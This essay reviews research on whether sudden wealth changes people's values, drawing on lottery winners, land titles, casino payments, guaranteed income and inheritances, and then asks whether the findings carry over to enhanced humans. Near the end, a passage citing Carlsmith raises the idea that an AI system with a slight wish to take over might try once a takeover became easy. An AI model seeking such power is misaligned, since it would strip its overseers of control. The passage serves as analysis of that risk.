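| Group | Outcome | Usual rate | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish winners | Conviction within 7 years | 3.77% | 0.187 | −0.107 to 0.481 |
| American winners | Prison within 7 years | 1.15% | 0.043 | −0.071 to 0.157 |
| Swedish children | Conviction within 10 years | 11.93% | 0.059 | −0.915 to 1.033 |
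| American children | Prison between ages 15 and 25 | 1.27% | 0.021 | −0.057 to 0.099 |

None of the effects is statistically significant. Cesarini and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether money prevents crime, and the winners' results are strong evidence that it does not. Swedes whose incomes are 10% higher have a conviction rate 0.3 to 0.4 points lower, but raising income by 10% through a prize lowered the rate by at most 0.08 points. The results for prison among American winners are similar. Most of the link between poverty and crime must therefore come from something other than a current lack of money. Money did not prevent crime even among the people most at risk, such as those in the poorest tenth.

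The upper ends of the intervals matter more for whether money corrupts. Each $100,000 could have raised the winners' rates by up to 13% in Sweden and 14% in the United States. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, the data would be consistent with a Swede who won $1 million having more than twice the usual risk of a conviction. These limits are looser than the limits on a protective effect because both estimates are slightly above zero.

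One of the planned checks makes an increase in crime look a little more plausible. When Cesarini and colleagues left out prizes above about $595,000, the effects on Swedish convictions (p = 0.046), fines (p = 0.049) and a catch-all category of "other" crimes (p = 0.012) became significantly positive. They ran this check on eight outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so chance could account for some of these results. Similar checks on the much larger American sample found no significant effect in any prize range.

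Even a real increase of this kind would be poor evidence of changed values. Many convictions are for minor offenses, and a fine matters less to someone with $200,000 in the bank. A driver who always thought speeding acceptable if he could pay the fine might speed more after a win without any change in his values. Economists have also pointed out that some crimes, such as taking illegal drugs, cost money, so people may commit more of them when they can afford to, though the estimated effect on drug crime was slightly negative.

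The absence of an effect doesn't prove that values are stable either, because a prize reduces the need to steal, which could hide a growing willingness to do so. Violent crime is a better test, because people seldom commit it for lack of money. Among Swedish winners, each $100,000 raised convictions for violence by an estimated 0.02 percentage points, from a usual rate of 0.64%. The margin of error allows an increase of up to about a quarter of that rate, so the test is not very precise.

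Richer people can also hire better lawyers, so conviction records might not show a rise in crime. The researchers therefore looked at who became a suspect, since a good lawyer has less influence at that stage. They estimated that a $100,000 win lowered the likelihood of becoming a suspect by 0.26 points, but this may also be due to chance.

An average close to zero could hide opposite changes, with some winners becoming more law-abiding and others less. Cesarini and colleagues tested for this without having to guess who changes in which direction. They estimated a separate effect for each of the 2,421 groups of comparable Swedish players, then shuffled the prizes at random within groups and estimated the effects again. If money had affected some groups differently from others, the real estimates would have been more spread out than the shuffled ones, but they were not. People in the same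 group could still have changed in opposite directions, since each group's estimate is an average.

The crime results may also help explain why winners' moral views stayed much the same. In Östling's account, people soften their views to excuse what they have started to do. Winners don't appear to have broken the law much more than before, so they had little new lawbreaking to excuse. But crime is a narrow part of morality. More than 96% of Swedish players had no conviction in the seven years after the draw, and a person can become cold, vain or unreliable without committing a crime.

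### Crime among winners' children

The children in these studies were under 18 when a parent won, so they spent part of their upbringing in a richer home. Studying them tests whether money affects the values people form, while studying their parents tests whether it affects the values people already hold. A child might become spoiled and reckless, or benefit from calmer parents and a safer neighborhood.

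Lottery wins don't seem to have changed crime on a large scale. Among Swedish children, a $100,000 family win raised the conviction rate by 0.06 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of almost 12%. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the gradient between children of richer and poorer Swedes. Estimates for violent crime and theft were slightly negative but not statistically significant. Another study found less minor crime among teenagers whose families received payments from casino profits, though their parents may also have had better job opportunities.

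The American data are much more precise because they include more than five million children. Cesarini and colleagues could rule out an effect as large as the gradient between children of richer and poorer parents, as well as any rise of more than about 0.1 percentage points per $100,000, compared with a usual rate of 1.27%. Parents with larger wins were slightly more likely to be married, and children of married parents commit less crime, so this imbalance could hide a small increase. When they compared siblings, which removes such differences between families, the estimated effect was still positive and not statistically significant.

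## Sudden wealth from other sources

The best lottery studies follow adults in rich countries, most of them middle-aged, who win a few hundred thousand dollars at most. Money might change people more if they were poor or young when they received it, or if they received far more. People also receive money and property from governments, tribes, charities and inheritances, sometimes almost at random, and researchers have followed some of these recipients.

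### Land titles near Buenos Aires

In 1981 about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. They had organized through the Catholic Church, and they divided the land into small plots because they did not want it to become a shantytown. They thought the land belonged to the state, but it was made up of thirteen tracts with different private owners. In 1984 the province passed a law to take over the land, compensate the owners and give the squatters legal titles. Eight owners accepted the compensation and five refused. One of the five later settled, but the other four were still in court two decades after the law passed.

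A family's chance of getting a title therefore depended on an owner's decision that nobody could have foreseen when the family chose its plot. Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky used this accident to test whether ownership changes people's beliefs. Their 2004 paper, *Property Rights and Beliefs*, was published in 2007 as *The Formation of Beliefs*. In early 2003, interviewers who didn't know what the researchers expected to find visited randomly selected plots. The analysis covers the 313 households that had arrived before the owners decided. The table shows the percentage who gave the answer the researchers considered more favorable to a market economy.

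| Belief | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | Buenos Aires residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can succeed on their own, without a large group | 32% | 44% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% | 67% |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| You can trust other people | 30% | 41% | 48% |

Title owners were clearly more likely to think that people can succeed alone and that money matters for happiness. The difference in trust was significant only at the 10% level, and the difference in belief about effort could easily be due to chance. The gaps on success and money were roughly 0.3 and 0.4 SD, whereas the Swedish survey of lottery winners, which used similar questions, ruled out increases above 0.05 SD per $100,000.

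The 2004 draft also has four questions about how things ought to be, which the two groups of squatters answered almost identically. Two of them, on flood relief and taxing the rich, concern government policy, so they measure opinions rather than values. The other two, which are closer to values, were whether it is fair to pay a fast, punctual bricklayer more than a slower one with a larger family to support, and whether it is right for a family to occupy land that its owner isn't using.

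The question about occupying land is the strongest test, because families with titles now had land to lose. If people adjust their sense of right and wrong to suit their interests, the new owners should have condemned squatting more often than neighbors who still had no title. They were 3 percentage points less likely to condemn it, a difference well within the margin of error.

With so few households, though, the researchers could have missed a modest change. The confidence interval for the squatting question runs from 16 points less condemnation to 10 points more. When they added up the answers to all four questions about what ought to happen, they could rule out a shift larger than about half the shift in beliefs.

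### Why titles changed beliefs when prizes did not

The most obvious difference between the squatters and the Swedish winners is that the squatters were very poor. A land title may have mattered far more to them than its price would suggest, whereas most Swedish winners were already comfortable, with a secure home and an expected pension.

Yet titles did not make the squatters much richer in cash. Galiani and Schargrodsky had already shown that families with titles built better houses and kept their children in school longer. They found no effect on access to credit or on earnings, according to 3ie's *Property Rights for the Poor*, a page on a project to replicate their work. When Di Tella and colleagues compared families with similar incomes, education and house sizes, the effect of a title on beliefs hardly changed. Ownership itself, or the security that comes with it, therefore seems a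 better explanation than wealth. The comparison isn't conclusive, because titles affected housing, and adjusting for something titles changed can distort the estimate.

If security were the cause, the effect might depend on families keeping their titles secure. In *The Deregularization of Land Titles*, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2016) returned to the settlement and found that many families with titles had later gone back to informal ownership. In the 2003 survey, however, families who received titles around 1990 held much the same beliefs as those who received them around 1998, so the effect showed no sign of fading by then.

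Another possibility is that the families without titles changed. A lottery player who loses is out only the price of a ticket, but these families had spent two decades not knowing whether they could keep their homes. Families with titles gave answers much like those of other Buenos Aires residents, while families without titles answered differently. Di Tella and colleagues suggest that people who had missed out might comfort themselves by deciding that money isn't important, and that failing to get a title might have made them less trusting. Nobody interviewed either group before the owners made their decisions, so the survey can't show which group changed.

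Families with and without land titles do not seem to have learned different facts about the world. They lived side by side, talked to their neighbors equally often and had similar access to telephones and television. The families with titles had gained the most from acting as a group, since a few squatters on their own would have failed, but they were more likely to say that people can succeed alone. Di Tella and colleagues see this as a hint that people adopt beliefs that are useful to them, and point out that this may be easier than changing their values. Someone who thinks greed is wrong can work long hours for money with a clear conscience if he comes to believe that everyone else does the same.

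### Casino payments to Cherokee families

In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians opened a casino on its reservation in North Carolina. Every six months the tribe paid part of the profits to all its adult members, whether or not they worked or lived on the reservation. The payments, which members expected to continue, raised the average household's income by about $3,500 a year, or 15%.

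By coincidence, researchers had been interviewing 1,420 children in the area and their parents since 1993, a few years before the casino opened. About 350 of the children were American Indian. *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) used these interviews to see whether the money changed the children's characters.

The children were 9, 11 or 13 when the interviews began. By age 16, the youngest group of American Indian children had lived with the payments for four years and the middle group for two, but the oldest had not yet had any. The researchers measured how the younger groups' development differed from the oldest group's, then subtracted the same difference among children who were not American Indian and whose families got no payments. This removes the effects of anything that influenced all local teenagers in those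 years.

The payments raised conscientiousness by 0.21 SD and agreeableness by 0.27 SD. Symptoms of behavioral disorders fell by 0.23 SD and symptoms of emotional disorders by 0.37 SD. The children who started out worst improved the most. If the estimate for agreeableness is right, the money helped make some children kinder, which is a change in character and probably in values too.

The personality ratings may be unreliable because they came from the parents, whose own mental health and relationships with each other and with their children improved after the payments began. A less anxious mother may describe the same teenager more kindly. The symptom counts are a little more reliable because they also drew on the children's answers. Neuroticism rose by 0.26 SD even though emotional symptoms fell, which is hard to explain if the measures were good. When the researchers compared each child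 only with the same child at other ages, the personality effects shrank, and the effect on conscientiousness was no longer significant even at the 10% level.

A casino also changes a community in ways besides the checks. Akee and colleagues found no change in parents' employment that could explain the results. But the tribe set aside a share of the profits for each child, to be paid at 18, and expecting that money may itself change how teenagers behave.

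### Whether age matters more than size

Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2020), in *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations*, found that the payments to these same families did not affect whether parents voted. However, children from the poorer families became more likely to vote as adults, which narrowed the turnout gap between them and children from better-off families. A 2018 working paper on the same data found that the parents' turnout did not change, however rich or poor they had been initially.

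Parents and children lived in the same homes on the same money, so the difference between them probably has something to do with age. By 16, a child in the youngest group had spent four years in a household that received about $14,000 over that time, while many adult lottery winners in Sweden received more than $100,000 with no detectable effect on their moral views. A small windfall may therefore do more to shape values that are still forming than a large one does to change those of adults.

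Swedish children whose parents won the lottery were no more likely to vote as adults or to avoid a criminal conviction. Sons of winners also scored no better on the psychological assessment for military service, which covers leadership and teamwork. If age were all that mattered, a prize worth many years of casino payments should have had some effect on these children.

Akee and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference. Families may treat a prize as a one-off but come to rely on a regular payment. The army's assessment also measures something different from the parents' ratings. They add that Sweden gives poor children much better health care and schooling than the rural United States does, so extra money had less to make up for.

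The casino estimates may instead be too large, as estimates from small samples often are. The American study of crime among winners' children covers more than five million people, including many from poor families, and it found no improvement. Crime is only one outcome, and the parents in that study won a single sum, but the casino study covers only a few hundred children in one community. The casino study suggests that a windfall in childhood can affect character, but its evidence is too weak to show that age matters more than the size of the windfall.

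### Guaranteed income

In a guaranteed-income trial, people receive regular payments without conditions. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count 122 such programs that began in the United States between 2017 and 2025. Only 52 have published results for individuals, and 35 of those compared recipients with a control group chosen at random.

The nonprofit OpenResearch ran a trial that measured political and social attitudes in detail. For three years, 1,000 Americans with low incomes received $1,000 a month, tax-free, and 2,000 others received $50 a month. In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, David Broockman, Eva Vivalt and their colleagues report that the money did not affect voting or other political participation, and that political preferences largely stayed the same. Richer Americans tend to be more conservative on economic questions, but the recipients did not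 move as far in that direction as this pattern would predict. Their trust in government and support for democracy did not change.

Recipients did become a little warmer toward other people. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated both their own racial group and other groups about 2 points higher than the control group did, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. They also thought more highly of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. The researchers' explanation is that people in a good mood judge everything slightly more favorably. In that case, the warmth would be weak evidence of a change in values, and it would probably fade with the mood.

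There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, both for individuals and for society, which is the opposite of what people who worry about handouts would expect. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt and others, 2024) found that recipients worked slightly less than the control group, so anyone who judged their work ethic by their hours would have wrongly concluded that it had weakened. However, recipients may have stressed the importance of work because they felt awkward about being paid for nothing.

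The researchers interviewed people from both groups, which studies of lottery winners have rarely done. One recipient said that she used to get stressed about politics but now cared more about conversations with her children and neighbors, "perhaps because life has changed me a little". People in the control group explained their interest in politics, or their lack of it, in much the same ways, so the money may not have caused her change, although a journalist might have credited it if she had won a lottery. Another recipient started going to political events because a friend she had met while volunteering took her along. Almost all recipients said that the money had not changed how they took part in politics, and the voting records are consistent with this.

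The payments are a limited test because everyone knew they would stop after three years. Recipients who expected to be poor again in 2023 had little reason to adopt the political views of rich people while the payments lasted.

### A Finnish payment that raised turnout

From 2017 to 2019, Finland's government ran a trial that paid randomly chosen unemployed people an unconditional monthly income. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, found that recipients were about 3 percentage points more likely to vote in municipal elections. Among people who were neither regular voters nor firm non-voters, the increase was 6 to 8 points. The higher turnout persisted in national elections after the payments ended.

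The Finnish payment of 560 euros a month was about the same as the basic unemployment benefit it replaced. Recipients gained mainly because they no longer had to prove they were looking for work and could keep the payment if they found a job. Wealth is therefore an unlikely cause of the higher turnout.

Brännlund and colleagues note that the Finnish team, in an earlier version, credited stronger social ties rather than income. OpenResearch similarly distinguishes government payments, where people may respond to how the government treats them, from charity payments, which can't have that effect. A person who no longer has to report to an official may feel more like a citizen and so more obliged to vote. If that is what happened in Finland, the trial changed something close to a value by treating people with respect, not by giving them money.

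The Cherokee payments also came from a government, the tribe's, and the adults who received them were no more likely to vote in American elections. They may not have connected the money with those elections, since it didn't come from the state or federal government.

### Inheritances

Inheritance is a much more common source of sudden wealth than the lottery, and people have long suspected it of ruining heirs. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie argued in 1891 that leaving a son great wealth usually weakens his energy and tempts him into a less worthy life. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen tested part of this claim in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993) by matching American estate tax records from the early 1980s to the heirs' tax returns from before and after the inheritance. A single person who inherited about $150,000 was roughly four times as likely to stop working as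 one who inherited less than $25,000.

Carnegie's claim was about character, but the tax returns show only that heirs stopped working. Some may have disliked their jobs for years, and lottery winners also worked less without any clear sign that their tastes had changed.

Inheritances are also a worse experiment than lotteries. The people who inherit most usually grew up in the richest families, and that upbringing may have shaped their attitude to work long before they inherited. Many heirs know roughly what they will get, so they may have saved less or chosen a more pleasant career years in advance. They would then change little when the money comes, which would hide part of the effect. The money also arrives with a bereavement, which can itself change what people want from life. If heirs cared less about their careers after a parent's death, a researcher could not easily tell whether the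 cause was the money or the loss.

### Jackpots

A study of lottery jackpots would avoid these problems, but few people win them and nobody has asked enough of them about their values. Even the results from the Swedish survey's moral questions don't usefully limit how large a jackpot's effect could be. If their upper limit of 0.034 SD per $100,000 grew in proportion to the prize, it would reach 34 SD for a $100 million jackpot, far larger than any difference between people.

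A logarithmic scale, which counts each doubling of a person's resources equally, is more realistic. A $400,000 prize multiplies the typical respondent's future household income of about $1.37 million by 1.3, and a $100 million jackpot multiplies it by 74. On the logarithmic scale, the jackpot is still about 17 times as large a change.

Very large wealth may also be a different kind of change from an ordinary lottery prize. A winner of $400,000 still needs to get on with her boss, her neighbors and her bank, while a winner of $100 million can replace all of them, and many of the people she meets will want something from her. If depending on others keeps people considerate, ordinary prizes would not reveal it, because they leave most of that dependence in place.

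Press reports can't fill this gap in the evidence because journalists look for winners who have lost everything or fallen out with their families. A proper study would compare players who won $10 million or more with players who won $10,000 in the same game. American tax records already identify both groups, but researchers would have to persuade the jackpot winners to answer questions about right and wrong.

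### Company founders and billionaires

Founders and billionaires, unlike lottery winners, were not chosen by chance, so a survey of them does not isolate the effect of having money as a lottery does. If billionaires turned out to care less than other people about what strangers think of them, there would be three possible explanations. They might always have been like that, and it might have helped them get rich. They might have become like that during twenty years of firing people and fighting competitors, or having the money might have changed them.

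The selection continues after a founder becomes rich. Imagine two founders who are each offered $50 million for their companies. One accepts because that is all the money she could want, and the other refuses because he wants to build something bigger. Ten years later, only he could be a billionaire. He already had that ambition when he refused the $50 million, though it may seem that wealth made him insatiable.

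Some evidence suggests that founders' views come before their fortunes. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed technology entrepreneurs, who supported redistribution and liberal social policies but opposed regulation of business, an unusual combination among the rich. The researchers attribute this combination partly to outlooks distinctive of people who go into the industry.

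The best-known data on billionaires' promises come from the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started in 2010. Signers make a promise, which is not legally binding, to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American research group, reported that the original American signers who were still billionaires had more than doubled their wealth since 2010, after inflation. Of the signers who had died, only about a third had given away half or more.

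A Giving Pledge signer who grows richer has not necessarily broken the promise. Someone with $1 billion whose investments return 7% a year, and who gives away 3% of her fortune every year, will have given about $600 million after 15 years and will still have $1.8 billion. She can keep her promise in her will, so a final judgment has to wait until her death. The records of signers who have died are better evidence, but few have died, and people disagree about whether money given to a donor's own foundation should count.

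Even if every signer had given as promised, that would not show whether wealth changes values. Signers were already billionaires when they made the promise, so there is no record of what they intended before they were rich. They are probably also more generous than billionaires who didn't sign, or more concerned with appearing generous. A signer who gives nothing may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted only good publicity from the start.

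Chance plays some part in business wealth. A falling stock market forces some companies to cancel a planned sale of shares to the public, while similar companies that applied a few months earlier make their founders rich. Interviewing both groups of founders, ideally starting before the planned sale, would come much closer to a lottery than studying any list of billionaires.

### Sudden wealth syndrome

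Some therapists believe that sudden fortunes harm people psychologically. In the 1990s Stephen Goldbart, a psychologist and co-founder of the Money, Meaning and Choices Institute in California, named the problem "sudden wealth syndrome". These therapists describe clients who feel guilty about their money, become isolated from old friends, suspect everybody's motives, watch the stock market obsessively and no longer know who they are. Many made their money in technology companies, and others inherited or won it.

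Sudden wealth syndrome is not an official diagnosis, and the evidence for it comes mainly from therapists' observations of their clients. People who cope well with wealth have no reason to see these therapists, and the therapists can't tell how many of their clients would have been anxious or lonely without the money. If sudden wealth commonly caused such problems, they should have shown up in the Swedish survey, where large winners' mental health was, if anything, very slightly better than that of matched controls. But a small minority could suffer badly without noticeably affecting the average, and the therapists' richest clients have far more money than the Swedish winners.

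People who write about sudden wealth syndrome often cite *The Ticket to Easy Street?* (2011), a study of bankruptcy among Florida lottery players by Scott Hankins, Mark Hoekstra and Paige Marta Skiba. About 1,900 of the 35,000 winners went bankrupt within five years, but that figure includes people who won small sums, so it does not show what large prizes do. Winners of $50,000 to $150,000 went bankrupt less often than people who won small sums for the first two years, and more often over the next three. The larger prizes postponed bankruptcies but did not prevent them. This is poor evidence that sudden wealth ruins people, and it fits better with the idea that winners went on handling money as they had before.

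The claim that clients no longer know who they are bears most directly on values. A father who has worked for thirty years to provide for his family may sell his company and find that they will never need anything again. He cares about them as much as before, but he no longer has to provide for them, and he may feel that his life has lost its purpose. A therapist could reasonably call this a crisis of values even if none of his values had changed. Over time he might find another purpose, which would be a real change in what he wants. Following such people for ten years would show how often that happens.

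## Whether the finding carries over to much greater ability

An enhanced person is a human whose intelligence or other abilities have risen far above the present range. Nobody like that exists yet, so nobody can check whether such a person would go on caring about the same things. Lottery winners are a possible substitute, and they suggest this argument:

1. A large prize suddenly gives an ordinary person many more options.
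2. Winners' values, as far as researchers have measured them, stay much the same.
3. Greater ability would affect a person mainly by giving them more options.
4. An enhanced person's values would therefore probably stay much the same too.

No published work seems to use lottery winners to argue about whether human values would stay stable under much greater ability. Economists who study winners write about taxes, health and work, and people who speculate about much more capable minds usually take their examples from elsewhere. The closest arguments come from the debate about AI, where some researchers treat humans as evidence about how values form.

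### Human beings as evidence

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope work on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want them to. They argue that their field theorizes too much about imaginary machines and neglects the intelligent creatures it could study. Many people care about things in the outside world, such as dogs or diamonds, and something in the way people learn must produce that caring, even if nobody yet knows what. Turner and Pope imagine aliens who hand over a few billion working computers, some with good values, and leave without explaining how they made them. Researchers would surely study those computers before trying to design their own.

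*Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends finding out why people trust some other people. In the discussion, a critic described a "pretty massive" gap between behavior that comes from evolution or early learning and the hard part of the problem.

Critics of Turner and Pope argue that people treat one another decently partly because they have roughly equal power, and that they treat animals, which have much less power, far worse. Defenders reply that parents have enormous power over small children and usually love them. They add that no bird can lift a ton, yet the aerodynamics that keeps birds in the air also works for cargo planes. Until someone understands how people come to care about others, nobody can say whether the process would still work at a much higher level of ability. This uncertainty is a fair reply to confident pessimists, but it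 doesn't justify confident optimism.

Another critic denies that human values are especially stable, arguing that people adjust to whatever happens to them and then call the values that survived their real ones. For example, people once valued having children and enjoying sex more or less as a bundle. Contraception let them enjoy sex without having children, and many now regard that as what they wanted all along, though a survey taken beforehand would have found very mixed opinions.

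Turner replied by asking whether anything in his argument depended on stable values, and it doesn't seem to. We could learn how values form by studying people even if their values changed often. He and Pope therefore give a reason to study lottery winners, but no reason to expect the winners' values to stay the same.

The critic's objection applies only partly to the lottery studies. Brännlund and colleagues chose their moral questions before they saw any answers, so they could not pick out the answers that stayed stable and call only those values. But readers of the results still can. Winners turned against taxes on wealth, and a reader could easily class this as a change of opinion just because it changed. If winners had become more tolerant of tax evasion, a determined defender of stable values could have called that an opinion about a bad tax. Deciding which questions measure values before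 anyone knows the results would avoid this problem.

### How small the prizes are

A prize of $100,000 is worth about $6,000 a year for 20 years. According to Brännlund and colleagues, a lump sum of that size moved the winner up the Swedish wealth distribution by 4.4 percentiles. The winner's rank changed by 2.3 percentiles for income from capital and 0.4 for income from work.

The largest monthly prizes are worth roughly $2.6 million as a lump sum, which would nearly triple the typical survey respondent's expected household income over the rest of their life. But very few respondents won anything close to that, and even they ended up about as rich as many couples with two good careers.

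Money and intelligence have no common scale, but we can roughly compare them by earning power. Suppose enhancement let someone earn ten times as much. A $100,000 prize raises the typical respondent's expected lifetime household income by about 7%, so a tenfold increase is about 33 times as large on a logarithmic scale (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.073). If effects on values grew in proportion, the Swedish confidence interval for moral views, which runs from −0.024 to 0.034 standard deviations (SD) per $100,000, would widen to between −0.8 and 1.1 SD.

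At the upper end of the range, the typical enhanced person would be more willing to excuse self-serving behavior than about 86% of comparable people. The Swedish estimate is close to zero, so it gives no reason to expect a change that large, but the data can't exclude it. A tenfold rise in earnings would also be a modest result for somebody with abilities far beyond the present range, since a few people already earn ten times the average.

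### More options or a different mind

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that greater ability mainly means more options. A lottery winner can pay for lawyers, travel and free time, but she still reasons as she did before the draw and still can't follow arguments that were beyond her then. Greater intelligence would change which arguments she can follow and which contradictions in her own views she notices.

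Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, thinks that a familiar mind in new situations is a much safer prospect than a mind that is itself new. He discussed this in a December 2025 talk, speaking only for himself, about how people could come to trust powerful AI systems. He imagined a brain emulation, a working computer copy of a particular person's brain. People could get to know the copy very well before giving it an important job, but he thought they should not, at the same moment, give it a drug that raises its intelligence and alters its psychology. A lottery win puts a familiar mind in new situations, while enhancement would be more like the drug.

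Östling's model of moral self-deception shows how much the difficulty of deceiving oneself could matter. In the model, a woman who flew twice a year rated the wrongness of flying at 8.3 out of 10 when κ, the difficulty she had in deceiving herself, was 10. A lottery win lets her fly more often but does not change κ.

Enhancement might change κ. If she became better at inventing excuses and her κ fell to 2, she would rate flying at 5 without taking any extra flights. If she became better at seeing through her own excuses and her κ rose to 50, she would rate it at 9.6. We can't learn from lottery winners which change is more likely, because their κ presumably stayed the same.

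Greater understanding may also unsettle the ideas people use to express their values. Physics students keep the same friends and taste in music after learning that solid objects are nothing like what they had imagined, but losing belief in God can change what a person lives for. A much more intelligent person would probably go through more upheavals of both kinds. Suppose each one has an independent 5% chance of changing something the person values deeply. An ordinary person who goes through one in a lifetime will probably keep her values, but someone who goes through 20 has a 64% chance of at least one such change (1 − 0.95²⁰).

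Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Machine-learning systems often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in, and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. A $300,000 prize is a mild test of this, since most Swedes already know people with that much money.

### The same values in unfamiliar cases

Even if an enhanced person's values didn't change at all, they might lead to choices that nobody expected. Scott Alexander explained why in 2018 on his blog, Slate Star Codex. People learn words such as "happiness" from everyday examples, which don't fully settle what the words mean. One person may come to think of happiness as a good quality of life and another as pleasant feelings. They will agree about almost every case they meet, because the two usually go together, but they will disagree about extreme cases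 where they don't. Alexander thinks that moral systems also agree in ordinary cases and disagree in extreme ones.

Suppose two sisters have always agreed about right and wrong, and both want other people to be happy. Each wins $300,000 and gives some of it to a children's hospital, so the prize reveals no difference between them. Then both become able to design a drug that keeps people in permanent bliss, unable to do anything else. One sister wants to give it to everyone, while the other finds the idea horrifying. Their values have differed since childhood, but the difference showed only when they gained an extraordinary power.

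Someone in Carlsmith's audience raised a similar worry. Two nearly identical people may agree about ordinary situations, but if each searches very hard for the best possible action, they will find strange options on which they disagree completely. Carlsmith accepted that intense searching is a good reason to worry, but added that it may matter less for people who refuse to do certain things. An honest person rejects lies as they come up and does not search for the most honest act possible. If two people draw the line around lying in slightly different places, neither is necessarily dangerous.

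This suggests that enhancement would be riskier for people who try to bring about the best outcome than for people who mainly follow rules. The Swedish survey asked whether certain kinds of behavior are ever defensible, so it is better evidence of the rules people accept than of the outcomes they would pursue if they could have anything.

### People who still need other people

Lottery winners live under the same laws as before, have the same relatives and mostly keep the same jobs. They still depend on people who will stop cooperating with them if they behave badly. Stable answers on a moral questionnaire could therefore reflect stable values or stable surroundings.

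Suppose a rule requires everyone to pay $1,000 a year toward care for the sick, and anyone who falls seriously ill receives $50,000 worth of care. If the risk of serious illness is 5% a year, a person gets back $2,500 a year on average, so she has reason to support the rule even if she cares about nobody else. A woman who wins $100,000 in a lottery faces the same risk and still has that reason. An enhanced person whose risk had fallen to 0.1% would get back only $50 a year on average, and would support the rule only if she cared about the sick or thought the rule fair.

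A lottery prize makes some kinds of public help less necessary to the winner, but Swedish winners did not detectably lose their support for redistribution. This suggests they had reasons for supporting it beyond what they expected to get back. The test is limited, though, because winners can still fall ill or grow old, so they keep some personal reason to support redistribution.

Power also makes it easier to act on desires that a person already has. Carlsmith makes this point about the fear that AI systems would try to take over the world. A system with a slight wish to do so might never try if a takeover would be difficult and require large sacrifices. The same applies to people. A man who dislikes a former business partner might pay $500 to see him ruined, but not risk prison for it. If he became clever enough to ruin his partner easily and secretly, he might do it, even though he disliked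 him no more than before.

We can learn little from lottery winners' choices about how people with much greater ability would act, because a lottery prize doesn't free anyone from the consequences of harming others. Even billionaires need employees, customers and courts. This is a serious problem for the argument, since people who worry about enhancement mostly care about what enhanced people would do. Carlsmith's own answer was "Not great" when he asked his audience how they would feel about a human being as an all-powerful dictator of the universe.

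### Money runs out and ability may grow

Swedish lottery winners spend their prizes over several decades, and their opposition to wealth taxes seemed to weaken as the money ran down. An enhanced person would presumably keep her abilities, and she might use them to gain more, so the influence on her views would be permanent rather than temporary.

However, Lindqvist and colleagues found that large winners were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. The money was therefore still affecting them when the researchers asked the moral questions, and a slow, lasting change in values would have had time to appear.

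The survey would have missed a short lapse soon after a win. Such a lapse hardly matters in a lottery winner, because someone who behaves selfishly for two years and then recovers does limited damage. The same lapse would be far more serious in a person with the power to change a country's laws or build a new weapon.

Studies that compare winners with other players also can't detect changes that happen to both groups. Both groups' values may shift with age, but the comparison shows only the effect of the money. A finding that winners' values did not change therefore means that they changed no more than other players' values, which could still be quite a lot over 20 years.

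With a longer life or faster thinking, small changes could add up. Suppose a person's view of some moral question moves by 0.1 SD a year in a random direction. After 25 years it will typically have moved about 0.5 SD (0.1 × √25). After 400 years, or as much reflection as an ordinary person could do in 400 years, it will have moved about 2 SD. She may then hold a position that would have appalled her at the start, even though each change seemed sensible to her when she made it.

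### What an average can hide

An average effect near zero can mean that nobody changed much, or that most people stayed the same and a few changed greatly. The difference isn't very important for describing how lottery winners behave as a group, but it would be if the few who changed had enormous power.

The Swedish survey can't exclude the possibility that a substantial prize seriously corrupts up to 5% of winners. For a prize of $300,000, the upper limit for the average softening of moral views is about 0.10 SD. The average would also be 0.10 SD if one winner in 20 had become more self-serving by 2 SD, a drastic change, and the other 19 had stayed the same. But the survey also gives no positive reason to believe that this happens.

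Among enhanced people, the worst case would matter more than the average. If each had a 1% chance of turning ruthless, a group of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one who did (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The harm would depend on whether the other 99 could stop that person.

Who becomes enhanced would also matter. Lottery winners are picked at random, but enhanced people would probably be volunteers, customers or candidates chosen by a government or company. If ambitious people were more eager to volunteer, the group might be dangerous even if enhancement changed nobody's values.

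On the other hand, a defender of Turner and Pope's approach points out that people vary enormously in how much they care about others, and that finding the best person in a thousand takes only about ten halvings of the group (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If values persist, choosing kind people for enhancement would be a promising precaution. But selectors could judge candidates only by how they behave in familiar situations, and both of the imaginary sisters who gave to the hospital would have passed.

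### Reasons to carry the finding over

Despite these objections, the lottery results should make us think it less likely that greater power changes values. Many people are confident that sudden wealth corrupts, and researchers have looked for signs of this in several areas. Swedish winners' moral views and trust in others hardly changed, large winners in Norway gave more to charity, and Cesarini and colleagues could not detect an effect on crime in Sweden or the United States. If gaining options generally damaged people's values, researchers should have found signs of it in some of these areas.

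Most of the changes were predictable. Winners turned against taxes that would have cost them money, but their views on immigration and the environment barely changed. We would expect this if people applied the same values to their new wealth.

The strength of this evidence depends on which theory it is used against. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that prizes of this size noticeably corrupt people and that they don't. She thinks the survey had a 95% chance of finding no change in moral views if the prizes don't corrupt people, and a 20% chance if they do. After seeing the result, she should be about 83% confident that they don't (0.95 ÷ 1.15). But someone who believes that only near-absolute power corrupts would have predicted the same result, so the survey gives him no reason to change his mind.

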